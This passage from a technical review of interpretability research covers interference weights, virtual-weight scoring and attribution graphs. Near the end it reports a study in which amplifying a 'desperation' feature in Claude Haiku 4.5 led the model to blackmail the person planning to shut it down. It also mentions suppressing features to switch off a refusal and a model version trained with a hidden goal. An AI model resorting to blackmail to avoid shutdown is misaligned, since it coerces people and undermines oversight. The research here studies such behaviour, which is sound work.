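| Chess | (−0.809, 0.588) | −0.809 |
| French | (−0.809, −0.588) | −0.809 |
| Weather | (0.309, −0.951) | 0.309 |

Only the weight of 1 is useful, but the later feature can still work well. With a bias of −0.31, a semicolon feature with an activation of 1 makes it fire at 0.69, and the larvae feature alone leaves it at zero. A text about larvae and the weather makes it fire at 0.31 without any semicolon, because the two inputs add up to 0.62. If such combinations are rare, the model loses little by storing five features instead of two. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found that training produced this pentagon in the kind of small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

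The problem remains even when the later features have their own encoder vectors. For $n$ earlier features, $n$ later features and a stream of $d$ dimensions, the virtual weights form the matrix $V = W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$, whose rank is at most $d$. If each later feature should read only its matching earlier feature, $V$ needs nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which would give it rank $n$. This is impossible when $n$ is larger than $d$, so the model has to drop some features or accept some unwanted weights. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) makes a similar point about a single dictionary with more features than dimensions, where overlaps remain even if training recovers the true features perfectly.

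Extra dimensions make the overlaps smaller. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.06. But a feature has a weight to every later feature, and the largest of 4,096 accidental weights will usually be above 0.2. A researcher who looks only at a feature's few largest weights is therefore likely to find accidental ones.

A useful weight between two features can also create a spurious weight between others. Chris Olah called this weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The interference between two weights depends on the overlap between their source features multiplied by the overlap between their target features. If both overlaps are 0.309, as for neighbours in the pentagon, about a tenth of the useful weight also appears between the neighbouring source and target features.

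However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that overlap between features that tend to occur together can reinforce the signal instead of adding noise. A model might benefit from a small weight between surnames and years, for example. The geometry alone therefore isn't enough to identify interference weights, and Olah, Turner and Conerly propose two other ways to define them. One compares each weight with the ideal value it would have if the features didn't need to share a space. The other measures how the model's loss changes when the weight is removed, and counts the weight as interference if its effect was irrelevant or harmful.

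They tried the second definition on a network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, and trained a second copy from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Most of the interference weights in this simple network are small, so a size cutoff would remove them. A cutoff doesn't work for a feature that Bricken and colleagues had found for base64, a way of encoding data as text, because its useful weights and apparent interference weights overlap in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly reproduced the overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of connections, but the network resembled the language model less closely when they trained it to convergence.

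### A language model written out weight by weight

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a model trained on real text. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so the paths between its nonlinear steps are fixed products of matrices. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and then multiplied out every connection:

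| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input token or position to output logit | 21.0 |
| Input token or position to transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Transcoder feature to output logit | 16.8 |
| Input to output logit through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Input to transcoder feature through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Input to input, for deciding where a head attends | 104.9 |

This gives about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters. When the transcoder's error is added back in, the expanded model's outputs match the original's exactly.

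Turner and colleagues score these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contribution to each logit, $p$ is the model's probability for each next token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a weight $w$ that connects a source with activation $s$ directly to the logit of token $j$, it becomes

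$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

Effectiveness depends on both the size of the weight and the probability of the token. If $s$ is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the researchers remove it. For a weight directly to a logit, this is

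$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big],$$

where $t$ is the token that really comes next. If $w$ is positive and the source is active, the first term is negative, because raising the probability of $j$ takes probability away from all the other tokens. The second term makes up for this only when $j$ is the right answer. A positive weight to a token that never comes next can therefore only do harm.

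### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", even though no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current input ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The largest weight from "IN" directly to the output is the one to "utions". Turner and colleagues found that "utions" never follows "IN" anywhere in the training set, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. The weight does little damage because the other paths keep "utions" very improbable. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second,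 and the other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capitals.

This example is good evidence that interference isn't just a result of poor dictionaries. Both ends of the weight are ordinary tokens, so the result doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

Large weights are sometimes meaningful. The researchers also describe a transcoder feature for Chinese text whose largest weights point to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European", which makes sense. Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Sorting makes more difference for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words. Its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some harmful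 weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

### An input list that gives the wrong rule

The most instructive example for a feature's inputs is a feature that fires strongly only on newlines. Its 50 highest activations all come from blocks of repeated declarations in code, in languages such as Java or C#.

Anyone reading the feature's largest positive input weights would conclude that it detects positions in the text, such as a certain number of tokens from the start. The weight from the newline token is positive but small, and many others are larger. Some whitespace tokens, including spaces, have the strongest negative weights.

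The position weights are misleading because information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. When Turner and colleagues plotted one contribution against the other over 271 texts, the slope was −0.993. The remainder never exceeded about 30% of the input the feature needs to fire.

Whether the feature fires actually depends on attention and inhibition. On both newlines and other whitespace in code, the attention heads bring in similar amounts of evidence from tokens such as "public" and ");". Negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then raise the amount of evidence needed for the feature to fire. As a made-up example, suppose the feature fires when its input exceeds 10, and the surrounding code contributes 12. A newline adds 0.5, so the feature fires, but a space subtracts 6, so it doesn't. Most of the input comes from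 the context, and the direct weights mostly serve to exclude certain tokens.

The weights from whitespace and newline tokens also score highest for effectiveness and helpfulness, so the researchers were able to find the right tokens using these two scores. They still had to compare the different inputs to find the rule, because a list of positive weights, or even of all the direct weights, wouldn't have been enough.

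### Weighting connections by what fires together

Helpfulness is too expensive to compute for every weight even in this small model. A cheaper way to filter out interference is to check whether the two features are ever active on the same token. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

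$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big].$$

This is the average contribution that feature $i$ makes directly through the residual stream, counting only tokens on which $j$ is active. Dunefsky and colleagues used it in their work on transcoders. Researchers at Anthropic later introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more importance to tokens where the later feature is strongly active:

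$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

Suppose a citation feature has a virtual weight of 0.6 from an insect larvae feature and 0.2 from a surname feature. If the larvae feature is never active at the same time as the citation feature, its TWERA is zero. If the surname feature's average activation, weighted by the citation feature's activation, is 2, its TWERA is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The correction therefore removes the larvae connection, despite its larger virtual weight, and keeps the useful connection from surnames.

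In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger production model, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Weighting by joint activity reduced the scores of many connections between unrelated features. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work only suggested these were interference weights, without further evidence. A connection that seems unused might matter on rare text outside the sample, and a strong negative weight might be why two features never fire together.

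TWERA also has the opposite problem. A feature with a virtual weight of only 0.01 but an activation of 50 would get a TWERA of 0.5 and outrank the surnames above. In practice, some tiny virtual weights do get very high scores, so TWERA reorders connections by their activation statistics as well as removing accidental ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that this makes it sensitive to the choice of dataset. Their method, WeightLens, doesn't need a dataset, but it excludes useful connections with weights of ordinary size.

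Inhibition is harder to measure with ERA and TWERA because both ignore tokens where the later feature is inactive. The newline feature's whitespace weights mostly take effect on such tokens, so they would score low. Effectiveness handles inhibition better because Turner and colleagues score each input weight by recomputing the feature's activation without it, which shows whether the feature would have turned on. Except where removing a weight changes whether the feature turns on, they found effectiveness quantitatively similar to the earlier scores, and they don't expect a more refined version to help much.

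### How much of the model can go

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a circuit short enough to read. To test this, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Share of weights kept | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the tokens. Measured by this improvement over guessing, removing 70% of the weights erases only about 0.2% of what the model has learned, and removing 85% erases about 1.4%. Removing the same number of weights starting with the smallest harms performance much more. Performance is also much worse when only 1% of the weights remain, which is roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

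The researchers also estimated helpfulness for random samples of weights. In a sample of 1,111, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But at moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cutoff separates them cleanly.

In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, but many of those had effects too small to distinguish from zero. The statistically significant ones still make up tens of percent of the weights, or tens of millions in a one-layer model. Many of these matter very little, since about 2.4% of all the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would account for 99%. Even the smaller set contains about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in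 the original model.

In this sample, the harmful weights' total effect on the loss was only about 8% as large as that of the helpful ones. Interference therefore does little harm to the model. The number of useful weights that remain is a larger obstacle for someone trying to read them.

These totals treat each weight separately, but the effect of removing several at once can differ from the sum of their individual effects. For example, each of the newline feature's two position inputs would look more important alone than the pair does together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, account for joint effects by training a mask over many components together and randomly varying how many it may keep. They have applied this to neurons, SAE features and raw parameters, among other components.

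Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look simpler in a different basis, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. That is plausible, since many separate token weights might express one general rule. But they haven't found such a basis, and the model's computation may simply involve many weak connections.

Another approach is to prevent dense connections during training. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori (2025) trained masks on the virtual weights so that each feature takes input from only a limited set of earlier features. In a run on the six-layer Pythia-70M with about 100 connections per feature, many of the connections made sense. However, a large share of the features never fired, and Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than sorting ordinary virtual weights by size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable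 circuits* (2025) trains the language model itself with mostly zero weights. This produces circuits that people can read but makes the model less capable, and the method is hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A model trained this way to be readable may also work differently from an ordinary one.

### From one layer to many

The one-layer model proves that a trained language model can contain large weights that only do harm. It is weaker evidence of how common they are in large models. Because it has only one MLP layer, it lacks the weights from one MLP feature to a later one, which transcoder traces use to show how a model builds abstract features from simpler ones. A larger model has more dimensions, which reduces accidental overlaps, but it also has many more features to fit into them. The tiny model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and in the toy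 networks further training changed the pattern of interference, so the exact shares may differ even in a fully trained model of the same size.

Someone looking for a goal in the weights might be alarmed by a large connection from a feature for being tested to one for deception, but its size alone couldn't show that the model ever uses it. Olah and colleagues think, though they aren't fully convinced, that alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, or at least give them much less attention than useful ones. Interference weights are still real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A connection that never matters on ordinary text could matter on such an input.

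Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. These graphs trace only the features that are active on one prompt.

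## Tracing inputs on a single prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs using the same basic formula as Dunefsky and colleagues, but makes three main changes. It uses a different kind of transcoder, tracks the transcoder's errors, and replaces the greedy search with a measure of each feature's total influence on the output.

### Features that write to many layers

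Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. One prompt was an analogy that paired Zagreb with Croatia and left the model to supply Copenhagen's country. A graph built from ordinary transcoders for this prompt contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. If the transcoders had missed one of the seven, the trace would have stopped there.

A cross-layer transcoder avoids such chains. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

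$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

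The shorter paths may be less faithful to the original model. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If this reinforcement happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder attributes later layers' computation to an early feature.

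Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of about 21.7%.

### Building the graph

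Putting the transcoder's estimates in place of all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But a substitute that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

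1. They run the original model and record where each attention head attends, the factors that rescale the stream, and the transcoder's error in each MLP output.
2. They hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed and add the errors back as constants. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
3. They draw a node for each input token, active feature, error and likely output token.
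4. They compute the edges between nodes, remove the unimportant parts of the graph, and group similar features by hand.

Adding back the errors guarantees the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t,$$

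where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives that link the stream at the two places. With attention and rescaling fixed and the MLP layers replaced, it simply adds up the paths through the stream and the attention heads. A target's total input, before its threshold, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop.

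Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A small made-up graph shows how this works:

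| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "Say Austin" 60%, Texas 30%, error 10% |
| "Say Austin" | Texas 40%, "say a capital" 40%, error 20% |
| Texas | The token "Dallas" 90%, error 10% |
| "Say a capital" | The token "capital" 100% |

Texas has an influence of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54 on the output. Tracing every path back to its start attributes 0.486 of the total influence to "Dallas", 0.24 to "capital" and 0.274 to errors. Errors therefore account for over a quarter of the total influence, even though they supply no more than a fifth of any single node's input.

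The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two large inputs that cancel each other, like the position inputs to the newline feature in the tiny model, would both look important.

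### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in cases ranging from state capitals to a version of the model with a hidden goal. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin" with 98% probability.

The lexical inputs are features for "Dallas", "state" and "capital". The Dallas features, with some help from those for "state", activate features related to Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. In parallel, the "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups raise the probability of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features without going through the Texas features.

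To test the chain, the researchers multiplied the activations of the Dallas features by −2 in the original model. The Texas and "say Austin" features fell to zero, while "say a capital" kept 88% of its activation. The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named a state capital, but no longer that of Texas.

They then suppressed the Texas features and injected features for other places, which they had found by running similar prompts about cities such as Oakland and Shanghai:

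| Injected features | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the Texas features to choose a capital. If it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, we wouldn't expect California features to produce "Sacramento". The places that aren't US states needed much stronger injections, perhaps because their features fit less well into this circuit.

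However, the experiment doesn't show that an MLP layer had to compute Texas. The embedding of "Dallas" might already share a component with those of other Texan cities. A feature could read that component linearly, and the graph would look much the same. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need to probe before and after the relevant layers, as in Google DeepMind's test on athletes.

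Grouping the features also hides some of the steps from words to concepts. Some features in the "capital" group respond most strongly to that exact word, while another responds to phrases for "capital" in several languages. The simplified graph merges them into one node, so it can't show whether the word-specific features feed the multilingual one.

### The same features in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts share no content words, but their graphs contain many of the same features. Of the 27 features they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning.

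The lexical inputs are the words for "small" and "opposite" in each language, along with signs of the language, such as a quotation mark in French text. In French, the model must combine the tokens "contr" and "aire" before it can respond to "contraire" as a word. The abstract features represent smallness, antonyms and saying something large. Separate features track the language and help select the word for the answer.

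The researchers changed each part of this computation separately:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a word for "little" or "tiny" in whichever language the prompt used. The synonym features had to be six times as active as on their original prompt, although the answer began to change at about four times.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English. The model answered with the English, French or Chinese word for "cold".
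- They replaced the features that track the language. The English prompt now produced the Chinese word for "big", the Chinese prompt produced "grand", and the French prompt produced "big".

The first two swaps are good evidence that the features are abstract, because features from an English prompt have the right effect in French and Chinese. They are weaker evidence about which inputs activate those features, because none of the swaps removes the features for "contraire" to test whether the antonym features stop activating.

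To test how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the features active on each version. They measured overlap as the share of features active on either version that were active on both. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the first and last layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller 18-layer model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still has a special role, since the multilingual "say large" features often connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

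### From bleach and ammonia to a harmful request

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Of the three cases, this one looks most like the Michael Jordan neuron, since the model has to respond to a combination of words that are harmless separately.

The lexical features respond to "bleach", "ammonia" and "clean". The graph also contains features for the dangers of mixing the two chemicals, then features for harmful requests in general, and finally features that make the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed different groups and recorded the model's most likely reply:

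| Suppressed features | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Writes a public safety warning |
| Features for the chat format | Gives an immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

In the first row, the harmful-request and refusal features also weakened, which supports the link from the specific danger to the refusal. The second row shows that the model can represent a danger without treating the request as harmful.

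The researchers used TWERA, the virtual weights adjusted for joint activity, to look for other inputs to the general harmful-request features. They found many features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer security. These mostly fire on ordinary text, whereas the general features mostly fire when a user asks a chat assistant for something harmful. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced the refusals and were strongly connected to each other.

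Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, its initial training on general text, and that fine-tuning then connected them to a new, general concept. As evidence, they note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But this text contains few refusals, so a dictionary trained on it could lack these features even if the model had them. Showing that fine-tuning created the concept would require looking for it in the model before fine-tuning.

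### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does on the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the role of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes does not come from errors. For a sentence from patent text that ends in "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence came from errors. With ordinary transcoders, errors accounted for 63%.

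Tracing can work much worse on unusual text. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual prompts may matter most.

They also tested whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked all pairs of features identically. They ignored signs in both measures, so they didn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes strengthening from suppression.

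Some of this agreement is almost automatic. To suppress a feature, the researchers remove its contribution from the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and run the rest of the model with its attention patterns also fixed. A direct edge measures how much of the source's contribution reaches the target along these fixed paths, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. If the graph shows Dallas activating Texas and Texas promoting Austin, a drop in the Texas feature after suppressing Dallas is only weak evidence for the graph, and the change in the final answer is a better test.

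A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, with the size of the change becoming unreliable faster than its direction. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over many.

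The choice of intervention makes the case studies look somewhat cleaner than this. Ameisen and colleagues typically suppress whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero to change the answer, possibly because the groups capture only part of the mechanism.

### Silent features and human judgement

A feature can matter because it is inactive, but a standard graph shows only active features. When asked which sport the fictional Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. The graph shows "can't answer" features that are on by default in chats. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress these default features, and the model outputs "Basketball". The suppression is essential to the answer, but the suppressed features that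 would need explaining are weak or missing in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing the two prompts and tracing the "can't answer" features separately. They confirmed it by strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt. The probability of starting a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and the most likely answer became "Chess", at 51%. Such comparisons work well when researchers already suspect what has been suppressed, but they have no obvious way to search tens of millions of inactive features.

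The labels and groups also depend on human judgement. In a graph of the 18-layer model recalling Michael Jordan's sport, the group for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it plays the same role on that prompt as the others in the group. They also report labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they labelled a feature as responding to sums that end in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

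Features are often narrower than the concept being studied, so some grouping is hard to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. They tried to group features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, and a person only has to approve the list of concepts. On two circuits about capitals, its graphs had average replacement and completeness scores of about 0.53 and 0.83. These scores measure how much of the graph the groups retain, but they don't measure whether the labels are right.

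### Adding attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but it can leave the most important step unexplained. Given a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and a second sentence that ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the attention score. A head computes the score from the streams at two positions, the one that attends and the one that it might attend to. If both streams are sums of features, the score is

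$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activations and directions of features at the attending position, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the other. Each term gives credit to a pair of features. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which tells them which scores to examine.

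In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the features for aunt and uncle names on "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

The method also showed that the step from "small" to "large" depends on a limited set of attention heads, which respond to "opposite" features at the end of the prompt. Suppressing those features in the French prompt made the model predict words like "peu" and "faible" instead of "grand". An MLP layer may help to recognise that the text asks for an opposite, but much of the conversion from one meaning to the other happens in attention.

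Attention heads also compare facts. When the model judges whether a banana is a given colour, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the colour is right, and another set if it is wrong. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question. They changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads. The heads then feed more abstract features for plausible or false statements. A trace that covered only MLP layers would miss this comparison.

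Other inputs still cannot be traced. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the model attends to the correct option because "correct answer" features are active there. These features seem to combine "1945" with the question's mention of the war's end, but error nodes hide the inputs that come from other token positions.

To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replace the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. These edges may hold only near the prompt being studied, which is the problem with gradients that transcoders were meant to solve. A newer approach from the research group OpenMOSS keeps the transcoders and adds a sparse replacement for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now produce such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that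 explain where the model attends.

### A test on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on GPT-2 small, using prompts that give the year a war began and leave the model to complete the year it ended. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The resulting replacement model matched 59% of GPT-2 small's tokens. The researchers built a graph for a war that began in 1711 and chose the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then measured which years each feature promotes for about 100 starting years.

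The method found relevant features without the careful experiments of the earlier study. The strongest input to the output "18" was a feature that fires before later years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Several others fire before the larger numbers in a sequence.

The features differ from the neurons in other respects. The neurons' effect depends clearly on the starting year, but the feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes years above about 60 almost regardless of when the war began. It would promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Other features respond to very few starting years. One is active only for 1706 to 1714 and promotes endings between about 10 and 30, while another is active only for 1711. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

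One unexpected feature promotes even numbers when the starting year is odd. It also fires before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents contrast in general. It may be an abstract feature, but Goodfire measured only its effect on the output and didn't test whether the same inputs activate it in both settings.

The differences may come from how Goodfire chose its features rather than from an error in the transcoder. Goodfire used a single prompt, which could favour features that happen to suit 1711, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also examined only the outputs of features at the last position. The replication therefore supports the claim that the method finds relevant features, but it provides little evidence on whether the edges into those features are correct.

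### Which features change behaviour

Two features can respond to similar text but have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) that a feature's connections to later features help predict whether it can steer a model. In their first example, two features for "green" are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

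TWERA helps explain the difference. The effective feature connects to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for colour codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

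| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. The later connections helped, but the predictions were still poor, and ten groups are too few to estimate the improvement precisely.

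The researchers also studied several features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. One feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening the first made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. This is a single preliminary example, and it shows the effect of strengthening the feature, not what the feature does in normal use. Still, it offers a way to distinguish a feature that causes a behaviour from one that only activates on text about it.

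## Following a fact through individual neurons

Before attribution graphs, researchers tried to follow computations through a model's own layers and neurons, often using factual recall as a test case. To recall a fact about a named person, a model has to turn words that mean little separately into an abstract concept, such as playing basketball.

### Enriched names and mixed neurons

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". It examined a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

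They first looked at what the residual stream contains at the last token of the subject's name. They converted the stream into scores for every token in the vocabulary, took the top 50, and measured what share were among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, called the "attributes rate", rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was about 4% in GPT-2 when computed from the average of the name's token embeddings. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

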